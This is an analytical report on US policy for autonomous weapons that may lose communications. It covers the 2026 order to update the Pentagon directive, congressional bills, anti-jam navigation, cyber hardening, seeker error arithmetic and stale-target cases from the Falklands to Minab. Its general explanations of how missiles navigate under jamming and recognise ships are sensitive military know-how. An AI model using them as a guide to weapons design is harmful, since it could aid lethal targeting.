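President Trump's order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and requires annual reviews after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's broader AI policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

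The memorandum doesn't mention jamming or lost links, but two of its general requirements conflict for a weapon that may lose contact. AI systems must be robust, meaning that they keep performing under a variety of circumstances, including outside their intended operating conditions. That favors a weapon that can continue without a link. They must also be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to watch what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do that when a weapon is out of contact. Limits set before launch don't fit this definition well, though the Pentagon could argue that they are a form of control.

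Another clause tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. The reference to contracts suggests that the White House was thinking largely of suppliers, but the clause's literal wording also covers an enemy with a jammer. One way to comply would be to use a weapon that needs no communications link.

*Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article published in the Washington Examiner in the week of the deadline, treated the update as still to come. It argued that building human control into the weapons' software would do more than better definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed widening the definition to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the strike. This change would matter for the missile sent at a chosen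 ship, which is currently semi-autonomous as long as an operator selected the ship, even if software found it and the operator agreed within seconds.

The White House also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, covering sensitive national security issues. The annex could contain guidance on weapons that lose contact, so even a published update might not include the whole policy.

### The response in Congress

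Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of updating the directive quickly. Gallego (2026) described the existing directive as a safeguard that keeps weapons within geographic limits and lets people terminate their use. He asked how the Pentagon would protect American troops, allies and partners if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He was right to connect testing with the speed of the update, because jamming is hard to reproduce realistically and a rushed developer may be tempted to test with the communications link working.

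Other senators wanted to put some of the rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* attributes their interest to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy. Hegseth had ordered suppliers in January to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then took coercive measures against it.

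The Senate's draft of the annual defense bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The bill hadn't reached the Senate floor when NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described it. Another Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would make it Pentagon policy to use autonomy and AI as much as practicable, subject to safeguards.

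A defense secretary can rewrite a directive without a vote in Congress, so a law would be harder to remove. But the law might do little to settle the problem of lost communications. NOTUS noted that the defense bill doesn't spell out what human judgment would look like, and the directive has left the same phrase undefined since 2012. Work would say that a commander who activates a weapon within sensible limits has already exercised that judgment, but someone who thinks a person must approve each target would disagree.

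The team preparing the planned Autonomous Warfare Command intends to consult Congress by December 31, 2026, about special powers to buy equipment, according to Vincent. The directive's testing requirements apply however the Pentagon buys a weapon, so faster purchasing alone wouldn't exempt the command's drones. If those drones could choose new targets when jammed, they would also need senior review, unless the update changes that rule.

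## Navigation and cyber protection without outside help

Pentagon rules require a weapon to finish its attack inside the area its commander intended, so it needs a reliable way to determine its position. An opponent who jams its communications link will probably jam satellite navigation too. That is one reason Robert Work wanted the weapons in his fifth building block hardened against electronic and cyber attack.

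"Hardened" has no single technical meaning. The closest official term is operational resilience, which CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center on cybersecurity, defines as the ability to resist, absorb, and recover from or adapt to a harmful event. For a weapon in flight, this mostly means being able to navigate when satellite signals fail and to reject false commands or software. Hardening helps a weapon reach its target whether a person or the weapon itself chooses that target. Engineers can harden a bomb aimed at a bridge in the same way as a missile that selects which ship to attack.

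Most long-range weapons combine several navigation methods, because each fails in different circumstances. The accuracies below are typical values, but they vary a lot between weapons.

| Method | What it needs | Typical error | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial unit | An accurate starting position | 1 nautical mile per hour for a good unit | Long flights without a correction |
| GPS with an anti-jam antenna | Satellites and room for several antenna elements | A few meters | Many jammers, or a strong one close by |
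| M-code, the military GPS signal | Satellites, a military receiver and secret keys | A few meters | Strong jamming |
| Terrain matching | A height map and uneven ground | Tens of meters | Over the sea or flat land |
| Image matching | Recent pictures of the ground | A few meters | Cloud, darkness, snow or rebuilt areas |
| Visual odometry | A camera and a measure of height | About 1 percent of the distance flown | Over water or featureless ground |

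### Inertial units and a half-hour flight

An inertial unit has gyroscopes that measure turns and accelerometers that measure changes in speed. The launching aircraft or ship supplies a starting position and speed, and a computer adds up the measurements to track the weapon's position from there. The unit receives no outside signal, so a jammer can't affect it. But every small measuring error carries over into all later positions, so the total error grows with time.

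A good aircraft-grade inertial unit drifts by about one nautical mile (1,852 meters) an hour. If the drift is steady, a missile that flies for 30 minutes on its inertial unit alone will be about 900 meters off. At 900 kilometers per hour, it will have flown 450 kilometers, so the error is only 0.2 percent of the distance, but that is enough to miss a building.

A navigation error of 900 meters may be acceptable against a ship, because an anti-ship missile has a seeker to find the target at the end of its flight. If the seeker searches a strip 10 kilometers wide, the ship's expected position is still well within view. The ship's movement during the flight is a bigger problem, as it was for the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile.

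Small, cheap inertial units can drift ten times as fast or more. Designers accept this drift in many guided bombs and drones because they expect satellite signals to keep correcting it. A jammer's effect on such a weapon therefore depends on how long it can block those corrections.

### Antennas that suppress jammers

An ordinary GPS antenna picks up signals from nearly every direction. An anti-jam antenna has several elements a few centimeters apart, so a jammer's signal reaches each one at a slightly different moment. A processor shifts and combines the elements' signals so that the jamming largely cancels out but most of the satellite signals remain. In principle, an antenna with four elements can cancel three jammers in different directions, and one with seven can cancel six.

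An antenna that weakens a jammer's signal by 30 dB, a factor of 1,000, cuts the jammer's range by a factor of about 32, because signal strength falls with the square of distance. A jammer that blocked GPS out to 32 kilometers would then block it only within 1 kilometer. A missile flying toward it at 900 kilometers per hour would lose GPS for the last 4 seconds instead of the last 128, and a good inertial unit would drift by about 2 meters in that time instead of 66. Even a unit ten times worse would drift by only about 20 meters, so a good antenna can make up for a cheap inertial unit.

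The opponent can respond with a more powerful jammer. One that transmits 100 times as much power would block the same missile out to 10 kilometers. The opponent can also set up more jammers than the antenna can cancel, which is easiest against small weapons that have room for only a few antenna elements. A jammer on an aircraft or satellite is also hard to counter, because it may lie in nearly the same direction as a GPS satellite, and the antenna then suppresses both signals.

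### M-code

M-code is an encrypted GPS signal for military users. The Pentagon has worked on it for more than two decades, according to GAO's *GPS Modernization* (2024). An opponent without the secret keys can't produce a convincing copy, so M-code gives strong protection against spoofing. It gives less protection against jamming, because drowning out a signal doesn't require a key.

The system depends on satellites, ground stations and receivers, and the ground stations have caused some of the worst delays. A new control system called OCX was due in early 2016, but the Space Force didn't accept it from the contractor until July 2025, and then found problems that would have put existing GPS services at risk. The Pentagon canceled OCX on April 17, 2026, after spending about $6.27 billion, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation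 Operational Control* (2026). The Space Force will instead upgrade the old control system, which already provides a basic version of M-code.

Receivers for weapons aren't finished either. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes a September 2025 test of an M-code receiver on a Gray Eagle drone. The Gray Eagle doesn't pass data to GPS-guided weapons, so the office wants another test on an aircraft that does, such as the B-2 bomber. A later receiver, with newer chips suited to guided munitions, should resist jamming better and will be able to use a stronger signal that new satellites can concentrate on one region. The report lists the first launch of these satellites for fiscal year 2027 and their entry into service for 2028.

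The RNT Foundation, which advocates for more resilient navigation, doubts that M-code will be worth the wait. Its *GAO* (2024) calls M-code a marginal improvement and suggests that Russia or China could easily overcome it. That seems too harsh about spoofing, which encryption makes much harder. It is more plausible for jamming near a well-defended target, where a weapon would still need a good antenna and an inertial unit.

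### Matching the ground below

Cruise missiles such as the Tomahawk have long been able to navigate by the shape of the land. A radar altimeter measures the missile's height above the ground, and a computer subtracts this from the missile's height above sea level to get a profile of the hills and valleys below. The computer then compares this profile with a stored height map. Over rugged country, only one path on the map is likely to fit, but over a plain, many paths fit about equally well. The open sea has no profile to match, so in a Pacific war the method would help mainly over islands and the mainland.

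Nearer the target, the weapon can compare its camera's view of the ground with a stored picture. This is more precise, but somebody has to supply the picture beforehand, and fresh snow or bombed buildings can spoil the match.

Better software and small computers now let drones do something similar throughout a flight. *SWA-PF* (2025), a paper on locating drones without satellite navigation, describes methods that compare the camera's view with a satellite image pixel by pixel, and others that compare only distinctive points. The paper's own method, a particle filter, keeps many guesses about the drone's position and gives more weight to those where the map matches the camera's view.

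*Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) describes software that finds the satellite image most like the camera's view, then aligns the two in detail to calculate a position. The full method did better than the first step alone on most of the flight paths. The researchers measured both average error and how often the method succeeded. A weapon needs to do well on both, since one false match could send it into the wrong valley. The inertial unit can help catch false matches. If it can have drifted by only 900 meters, the computer should reject a match 20 kilometers from the inertial position estimate.

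Visual odometry needs no map. The computer compares each picture from a downward-facing camera with the one before it and calculates how far the camera has moved and turned. *Evaluation of Image Matching Methods for Visual Odometry on UAVs* (2026) tests several ways of finding the same points in both pictures and compares the resulting flight paths. The whole path matters because small errors accumulate, as they do in an inertial unit. An error of 1 percent of the distance flown would put a drone 1 kilometer off after 100 kilometers. Waves move and look much alike, so the method is a poor choice over open water.

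All these camera methods recognize places. Matching a river bend to a satellite image is a different task from deciding whether a truck is a missile launcher, even if similar software can do both.

### Protecting commands, software and parts

Encryption prevents an eavesdropper from reading commands. Authentication lets the weapon check who sent them. The sender's computer calculates a short code from the command and a secret key, and the weapon repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the codes differ, it ignores the command. Each message also contains a counter or a time, so the weapon can reject a genuine command that an opponent records and resends. The Ukrainian unit that brought down Russian drones with a false command to reconnect would probably have failed if the drones had checked commands this way.

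Digital signatures can protect software in a similar way. The developer signs a program with a private key, and the weapon uses the matching public key to check that nobody has changed it since. Target coordinates, maps and libraries of enemy ships can be signed too. But a signature shows only who approved a file. If an intruder alters the program before the developer signs it, or an analyst types in the wrong coordinates, the weapon will accept the result.

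Some weapons land without exploding, and an opponent who finds one can search it for cryptographic keys and software. Designers can store the keys in a chip that erases them when somebody opens the case. A good laboratory may still get around this, so it is safer to give each weapon its own keys, because one captured weapon then doesn't expose the others.

A counterfeit or altered chip could defeat these protections from inside. Buyers can trace parts to their makers and test samples, but they can't take every chip apart. The test office recommends cyber assessments of suppliers and of the facilities that write military software.

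### What cyber tests found

In 2018, GAO reported that Pentagon testers routinely found cyber weaknesses that threatened the missions of weapons under development. The department had only recently made the problem a priority, according to Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018). GAO studied test reports and interviewed officials from nine major programs, a sample that HSToday describes as non-generalizable, so the findings couldn't show what share of all weapons had such weaknesses.

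In fiscal year 2023, DOT&E found that "relatively simple" cyberattacks by radio caused critical disruptions to missions. These attacks are especially relevant to connected weapons because an attacker could get in through any radio link.

The latest annual results are better but still poor. The test office judged the survivability of 12 military systems in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Six passed, four failed and two passed in part, with the shortfalls mainly due to cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems had passed, or 30 percent. The improvement may be real, but with only 12 systems, a true pass rate of 30 percent would still produce six or more passes about one year in eight. Not all the systems were weapons, and survivability includes physical attack, so these figures don't show how likely it is that someone could hack a missile.

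Other evidence in DOT&E's report suggests that military networks have become better defended. Pentagon hackers who play the enemy in exercises are finding it harder to get in and stay in. But some tests put networks or parts of a system off limits to them. The office also tests against cyber threats more often than electronic ones, and wants more and better jammers for its test ranges. A weapon could therefore pass its cyber tests without facing the jamming it would meet in a war with China.

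The public can learn little about any particular missile. In May 2025, the Navy tested the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile for cyber weaknesses with the developers' cooperation. A simulated enemy attack was to follow, but the office planned to put its overall evaluation of the missile in a classified report.

Pentagon instructions require cyber testing during development, even for prototypes, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, but programs don't always test on time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines plans two key cyber tests after production starts, which leaves less time and money to fix what the testers find. A missile program that tested late would face the same problem, with perhaps hundreds of missiles already in storage.

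The test office also has fewer people to catch such problems. GAO concluded that staff cuts since May 2025 limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Staff told GAO that they especially lacked expertise in electronic warfare. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* notes that GAO identified a risk but did not confirm that any faulty weapon had reached troops. Still, this is a bad time to lose that expertise, because the Pentagon wants weapons sooner and expects them to face heavy jamming.

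### A weapon that nobody can reach or correct

A weapon with no communications link gives an opponent fewer ways to interfere with it in flight. Nobody can send it a false command, even with stolen keys. It may still take in satellite signals, camera images or radar echoes, which an opponent can falsify with a spoofer or a decoy. False inputs could send the weapon to the wrong place, but taking over its software that way is much harder.

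An intruder would have a better chance before launch, at the factory, in the depot or through the computer that loads the targets. Removing a missile's radio does not prevent this kind of access. In fiscal year 2025, the test office sponsored nine exercises that tested the physical security of military sites. The teams found weaknesses at several sites that would let an intruder go on to attack the computers.

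It also prevents the crew from correcting their mistakes. One wrong digit in the minutes of a target's latitude moves the aim point by at least a nautical mile, about twice the inertial error in the half-hour example. Accurate navigation would not correct this error. If the crew noticed the mistake five minutes after launch, they would need a working link to send new coordinates or cancel the attack in the remaining 25 minutes.

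A software fault can be worse, because every missile of the same type may have it. If a program confuses two similar stretches of coast, a whole salvo of 20 missiles could go astray. The crew could fix the program before firing again only if they found out what had gone wrong, and missiles without a link can't transmit that information.

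## Old target data and the risk of striking the wrong object

A weapon with good navigation arrives where its crew sent it, but the target may have left by then. The crew choose that location using cueing data, which is information about where a target is or what it looks like from a source outside the weapon, such as a satellite, a patrol aircraft or another ship's radar. Cueing data is stale when it is so old that the target may have moved or changed. A working link lets the network send a newer position during the flight. Without a link, the weapon has to search for its target if the target moves.

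### How far a ship can get in 90 minutes

If nobody knows which way a ship went, it could be anywhere inside a circle around its last known position. The circle's radius is the ship's top speed multiplied by the time since a sensor last detected it. The area grows with the square of the radius, so doubling that time quadruples the area.

Suppose a satellite locates a 30-knot warship 30 minutes before a missile's launch, and the missile then flies for 60 minutes. The data is 90 minutes old when the missile arrives, so the ship may be anywhere within 45 nautical miles of its reported position, an area of about 6,360 square nautical miles. If one short message gives the missile a new position 10 minutes before it arrives, the radius shrinks to 5 nautical miles and the area to about 79 square nautical miles, which is 81 times smaller.

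The missile may not have enough fuel to search the larger circle. If its seeker examines a strip 10 miles wide, the missile would have to fly about 8 miles to cover the smaller circle and 636 miles to cover the larger one, and the ship would keep moving during the search. TASM, the Navy's retired anti-ship Tomahawk, had a total range of about 450 nautical miles, according to Naval Gazing (2020), a naval history site.

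This calculation assumes that the target position reported by the satellite was exact. In a 1985 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Commander Cuccias, a former Navy officer, worked through a case in which the first report could be 100 miles off. He calculated the search radius as that error plus the distance the target could travel during the delay. In the example above, an error of 10 miles would increase the search area by half. The missile's navigation error adds a little more.

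In other respects the circle is a worst case. Ships seldom run at top speed for 90 minutes, and coastlines, minefields and their missions limit where they can go. If planners knew the ship's course to within 30 degrees on either side, they would have to search only a sixth of the circle. But a captain who suspects that a satellite has just passed overhead can make that estimate wrong by turning.

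### Bystanders and false identifications

A large search area is dangerous mainly because it contains other ships. Suppose there is one for every 200 square nautical miles. The larger circle then contains about 32 other ships on average, and the smaller one 0.4.

Suppose also that the seeker accepts the true target 95 percent of the time and each bystander 2 percent of the time. If it examined every ship in the larger circle, it would accept 0.95 true targets on average and 32 × 0.02 = 0.64 bystanders. The share of acceptances that are correct is:

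0.95 / (0.95 + 0.64) ≈ 60 percent

With the update, it is:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.4 × 0.02) ≈ 99 percent

The seeker is equally good in both cases, but it makes more mistakes with the old data because it examines about 80 times as many bystanders.

The amount of traffic matters as much as the age of the data:

| Other ships per square nautical mile | Bystanders, data 90 minutes old | Correct acceptances | Bystanders, data 10 minutes old | Correct acceptances |
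|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3 | 94% | 0.04 | 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 32 | 60% | 0.4 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 318 | 13% | 4 | 92% |

A missile using old target data can do fairly well in nearly empty ocean, but in a crowded strait even one with a good seeker would select far more bystander ships than real targets.

A real missile would probably attack the first ship it accepted instead of examining them all. If it came across the ships in random order, it would hit the target about 70 percent of the time, a bystander 27 percent and nothing 3 percent. With the update, it would hit a bystander in fewer than 1 attack in 200.

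These figures can be put into the earlier formula for deciding whether to let a weapon choose its own target when its link fails. With the 90-minute-old data, the permission is worth giving only if hitting a bystander is less than about 2.6 times as bad as hitting the warship is good. With the 10-minute-old data, the limit is more than 200 times. Few commanders would give permission with the older data if the bystander might be a ferry.

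All the inputs are invented. The arithmetic assumes that the target is somewhere inside the circle, that the seeker scans every ship it passes once, and that other ships are spread evenly, although real traffic bunches into lanes. The most doubtful assumption is that the seeker classifies each ship independently. A seeker that mistakes one ferry for a destroyer will probably mistake its sister ships too. An average error rate of 2 percent might consist of almost no errors on fishing boats and a great many on coast guard cutters.

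Better recognition could in principle make up for the missing update. To be right 99 percent of the time in the larger circle, the seeker could accept only about 1 bystander in 3,300, instead of 1 in 50. Testers would find such a low rate hard to prove, because they would need about 10,000 trials without a false acceptance to be 95 percent confident of it. The trials would also have to include the kinds of ship and weather that the missile meets in war.

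### How a machine recognizes a target

A seeker measures heat, visible light, or the echoes of its own radar. Some seekers also pick up radar signals from the target. The software first separates possible objects from the background, such as a hull from the waves. It then compares each object with a stored library or passes the image to a neural network trained on labeled examples. Both methods score how well the object matches each type of target. If the score is above a threshold the designers chose, the weapon accepts the object.

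Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Suppose a stricter setting cut false acceptances in the example from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, but cut true acceptances from 95 percent to 80 percent. In the larger circle, about 83 percent of acceptances would then be correct, up from 60 percent, but the missile would reject its real target one time in five.

The sensor limits how well the software can tell ships apart. A simple radar seeker measures little more than the direction, distance and strength of an echo. That may be enough to tell a large ship from a small one, but not an aircraft carrier from a container ship. An infrared camera shows the ship's outline. A receiver for radar signals can provide stronger evidence that a ship is a warship, because merchant ships don't carry air-defense radars.

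Warships can respond by switching off their radars. A CIMSEC article on naval tactics notes that a silent warship can follow a normal shipping lane and imitate the merchant ships around it. Merchant ships keep their radars on, however, so the silence is suspicious up close. A naval commander with hours of tracking data can notice this, but a missile that first detects the ship a few minutes before impact has much less data to compare it with.

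Combining sensors helps a weapon avoid striking the wrong object. The National Academies described a planned American munition, the Brilliant Anti-Armor Technology submunition, that would use both sound and infrared to search for vehicles in an area several miles wide. An Army missile was to carry six of them as far as 190 miles, according to CNAS (2021). If a weapon using sound alone would mistake 10 percent of the wrong vehicles for targets, and one using infrared alone 20 percent, a weapon that required both to match would mistake only 2 percent, as long as the errors were unrelated. The errors are often related, however, because a civilian truck with a big diesel engine is both loud and hot.

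### What makes recognition fail

Militaries seldom publish the error rates of their seekers, so most measured results come from research on public collections of images. American researchers gathered the best-known radar collection, MSTAR, in the mid-1990s, and it contains images of ten types of vehicle. For about a decade, good programs have correctly identified around 99 percent of the vehicles in its test images when the training images were taken from nearly the same downward angle. Accuracy has usually been much lower when the test images came from a far steeper angle, because the radar echoes and the vehicle's shadow change shape. Even the 99 percent figure overstates how well the programs recognize vehicles, since images of the same type of vehicle often share a background that a program can learn instead.

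Image-recognition programs have similar trouble with ordinary photographs. ObjectNet, a test from 2019, shows household objects from odd angles and in unusual places, such as a chair lying on its side. The leading programs of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on the standard test. Larger models have since recovered most of that loss, so the 2019 scores are a poor measure of what software can do in 2026. The result is still a good reason to distrust an accuracy figure from one set of images when the weapon's cameras will record different ones. Engineers may have hundreds of pictures of an enemy destroyer in port and none taken at night, in heavy seas, from the missile's angle.

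Cloud and heavy rain weaken infrared signals, while rough water returns radar echoes that can hide a small vessel. Damage changes a ship's appearance, so a ship set on fire by an earlier missile may no longer resemble anything in the library.

The enemy will also try to cause mistakes. Chaff, a cloud of fine metal-coated fibers, returns a strong radar echo, and inflatable reflectors floating beside a ship can produce an echo as large as the ship's. Engineers can train software to reject decoys they have seen, but the enemy has a strong reason to hold back new ones until the war.

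Civilian objects that look like military targets are a harder problem, because sometimes no sensor could tell them apart. China's military has rehearsed landings with civilian ferries. The same type of ship might carry tanks one day and families the next, with the same hull, engine and radar. Recognition software can identify the type of ship, but whether an attack is lawful depends on what people are using the ship for. That information usually has to come from outside the weapon, and a weapon without a communications link can't receive it.

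### The Tomahawk that searched for ships

The US Navy had to deal with old target data long before Chinese jamming was a concern. Holland's *Outlaw Shark* describes the exercise of that name as the first successful effort to combine systems to target a ship beyond the range of the shooter's own sensors. According to Naval Gazing, the delay between sensor and shooter fell from several hours in the early 1970s to usually less than one hour in the system the Navy put into service. Cutting the delay from four hours to one shrinks the area where a 30-knot ship could be from about 45,000 square nautical miles to 2,800, before accounting for the missile's flight time.

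TASM dealt with the remaining uncertainty about the target's position by searching. According to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, the missile flew a winding path near the expected position and tried to pick up the target's own radar signals before switching on its radar seeker. The search used enough fuel to cut the missile's effective range from 450 nautical miles to about 250.

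In 1985, Cuccias asked whether the Navy had spent millions on a missile that it could not use at sea. He listed the evasive answers he usually heard, such as "we don't need eyes because other shipping shouldn't be there". He proposed sending a drone ahead of the missile to search with radar and transmit the results to a crewed Harrier jet, whose pilot would pick out the ships most likely to be targets. The task group would launch a Tomahawk only after the drone had taken a closer look at those ships, and the missile would receive course corrections on the way. Cuccias admitted that the method would fail if the search area contained 100 ships. It would also fail under heavy jamming, because every step after the first depends on a radio link.

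The Navy withdrew TASM in 1994, according to Military Wiki. A history of the Tomahawk from the U.S. Naval Institute attributes the missile's short service to the difficulty of identifying and targeting ships several hundred miles away, and to its subsonic speed, which gave fast ships time to get away. TASM was intended mainly for use against the Soviet fleet, so the end of the Cold War probably contributed to its retirement along with these limitations.

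The Navy has since revived the anti-ship Tomahawk with better communications. In January 2015, the destroyer USS *Kidd* fired a Tomahawk that hit a moving ship off California. *Pigeons Sitting on Stacked Containers Blasted by Tomahawk Missile* (Almeida, 2015) reported that the program's manager said the test demonstrated the viability of long-range communications. The newer Maritime Strike Tomahawk has a seeker for moving ships, upgraded communications and a range of about 1,000 miles, according to Army Recognition. A flight that long takes around two hours, in which a 30-knot ship can move 60 nautical miles. If jamming blocked the updates, the crew would face much the same problem as with TASM, though with a better seeker. The Navy's more direct answer is the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which is meant to find specific targets within groups of ships with less outside help.

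### *Atlantic Conveyor* and *Jagvivek*

On May 25, 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets fired Exocet anti-ship missiles at a group of British ships. The pilots were trying to hit an aircraft carrier, but they fired at radar echoes. The missiles missed the British warships, which had launched chaff, and hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship that had no chaff launchers. Twelve people died. The ship was carrying helicopters and supplies for the British landing force, and the loss of three heavy-lift Chinooks meant many troops had to cross East Falkland on foot.

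Argentina therefore gained a good deal from hitting the wrong ship. That was luck, because a container ship full of commercial cargo would have looked much the same on the missile's radar. The data wasn't old, since the Exocets flew for only a few minutes and the carrier could not have gone far in that time. The missiles hit another ship because decoys had hidden the nearer targets and the seeker couldn't distinguish between types of ship.

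In December 1988, an American F/A-18 from the carrier *Constellation* fired an unarmed Harpoon missile at a target hulk during an exercise off Hawaii. The missile locked on to the *Jagvivek*, an Indian freighter bound for Singapore, and killed one of the crew. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), the Navy said the freighter's path had been close enough to the line of fire for the missile to home in on it.

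The Navy also said that the area was closed to commercial shipping, as Deseret News (1988) reported. But the freighter's captain, P. M. Mirchandani, said that he was following a course the Navy had given him, and that someone had told him he was out of the danger area 40 minutes before the missile hit. The Navy could not confirm this, according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

The accident is useful because it happened in favorable conditions. Nobody was jamming anything, and a target hulk hardly moves. At 684 miles per hour, a Harpoon covers its nominal range of 65 miles in less than six minutes, so the Navy's data on the target was as good as such data gets. But the Navy was wrong about the position of another ship. If Mirchandani was right, its latest information on that ship was 40 minutes old, and a freighter making 12 knots covers 8 nautical miles in that time.

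Stale data can therefore enlarge the area a missile must search at sea, and it can leave the crew wrongly believing that the area is empty. That error defeats a common precaution for autonomous weapons, which is to use them only where there are no civilians. Two accidents can't show how often missiles go astray, since the number of similar shots that went well is unknown. But they do show that a seeker can pick the wrong ship even when the weapon flies for only a few minutes.

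### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

A missile can strike a building without searching for it, because buildings don't move. But the strike depends on correct coordinates and a correct description of what stands there, and an old record can be wrong about either.

The best-documented American case is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. A B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the embassy and killed three people. The bombs worked as designed, but the intended target was the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a military supply agency about 300 meters away.

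CIA director George Tenet explained the error to a House committee that July, saying that his agency had the headquarters' street address but no coordinates (Tenet, 1999, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*). An intelligence officer tried to work out the position from three maps, using a land-navigation technique that gives only an approximate location, and arrived at the embassy instead. None of the reviewers asked how the officer had found the position, so they took it as fact.

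The check that should have caught the mistake then failed because its data was old. Before a strike, analysts search databases for embassies, hospitals and schools near the target. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still placed it at its old address, about four miles away, so the search found no sensitive building near the aim point. A 1997 map showed a building at the new site but didn't identify it, according to a Pentagon official in the *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*.

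Tenet thought critics made too much of the map, because any city map is out of date the day after it is published. He blamed the databases. They were built to catalog targets, so embassies received little attention, and agencies had cut back on the dull work of maintaining records in order to support current operations. Several American officials had visited the embassy at its new address, but the people preparing the strike were not looking for an embassy and so did not consult them.

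One intelligence officer nearly prevented the attack. Three days before it, he phoned the task force in Naples to say he thought the headquarters was a block away from the chosen building. He then left for a training course. When he returned on the day of the strike, he learned the building was on that night's list. By the time he reached someone in Naples, the bomber was on its way. The people he spoke to thought he meant that the building still belonged to the supply agency and was a legitimate target, even if it wasn't the headquarters.

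This last call weakens the hope that a working link would fix such errors. A clear order might still have turned the crewed bomber around. But somebody has to recognize a mistake before a link can carry the correction, and even the officer with doubts didn't suspect that the building was an embassy.

Tenet's testimony is limited as evidence because he was explaining his own agency's failure. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre, who testified beside him, also called the bombing accidental in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, but China has never accepted that explanation. Tenet is more believable on the state of the databases, because there he was admitting fault. He later told Congress that the bombing had been "a painful wake-up call" about keeping the databases current, according to FAS (2000).

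### The school in Minab

The same weakness appears to have contributed to a much deadlier strike 27 years later. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children.

The school's building had once been part of a neighboring Revolutionary Guard base. Iran had fenced it off and converted it more than a decade earlier, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). A preliminary military investigation found that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, people briefed on it told The New York Times (2026).

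A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who prepared the targets never learned of it. Some databases also carried warnings that information on Iranian targets was badly out of date. Sources quoted by Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said that senior commanders bypassed these warnings to supply targets quickly at the start of the war.

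The evidence is weaker than for Belgrade because it comes mostly from unnamed officials. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States was responsible, then conceded in July that old intelligence or a mistake was possible. DeCamp (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* that in mid-October the Pentagon still planned to hold its report until after the midterm elections. But the accounts agree on the main point, and the investigators' reported finding is against their own side's interest.

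Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that artificial intelligence turned faulty intelligence into strikes faster and left less time to check it, even though AI may not have created the faulty intelligence. The general point is sound. If 1 percent of the buildings on old bases changed use each year, about 10 percent of ten-year-old records would be wrong, and a system that produced targets ten times as fast would produce ten times as many wrong ones unless people also checked them faster. The evidence that AI was decisive at Minab is weaker, since old data and hurried commanders were to blame according to the leaked accounts.

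The error in both strikes was already in the orders. Jamming played no part, and a weapon with perfect communications would have hit the same buildings. Image matching at the end of the flight would not have helped much either, because it confirms only that the missile has reached the chosen building. A school that used to be a barracks will still match if its outline hasn't changed.

More capable software might detect a playground or a fence that wasn't in the old image, and designers could program the missile to abort the attack in such cases. A missile that can only abort is much less risky than one that can also select a new target, because its mistakes would waste a missile rather than kill people somewhere else. It would still need a safe place to crash and would have only seconds to find one.

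## How the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile finds and identifies a ship

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, or LRASM, is the US Navy's most direct attempt to hit a moving ship when target data is imprecise and communications are unreliable. An aircraft launches it from hundreds of miles away, and the missile finds the ship with its own sensors near the end of the flight. Engineers designed it from the start to work despite jamming. The Navy has hundreds of them, and people disagree about whether the missile is an autonomous weapon.

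### From an urgent request to a test off California

The program began with an urgent request from the US Pacific Fleet in 2008. The Navy's standard anti-ship missile, the Harpoon, dated from 1977. To develop a replacement, DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, worked with the Office of Naval Research to add new sensors to the JASSM-ER, a stealthy cruise missile for land targets. According to DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013), the new missile was meant to depend less on surveillance aircraft, network links and GPS.

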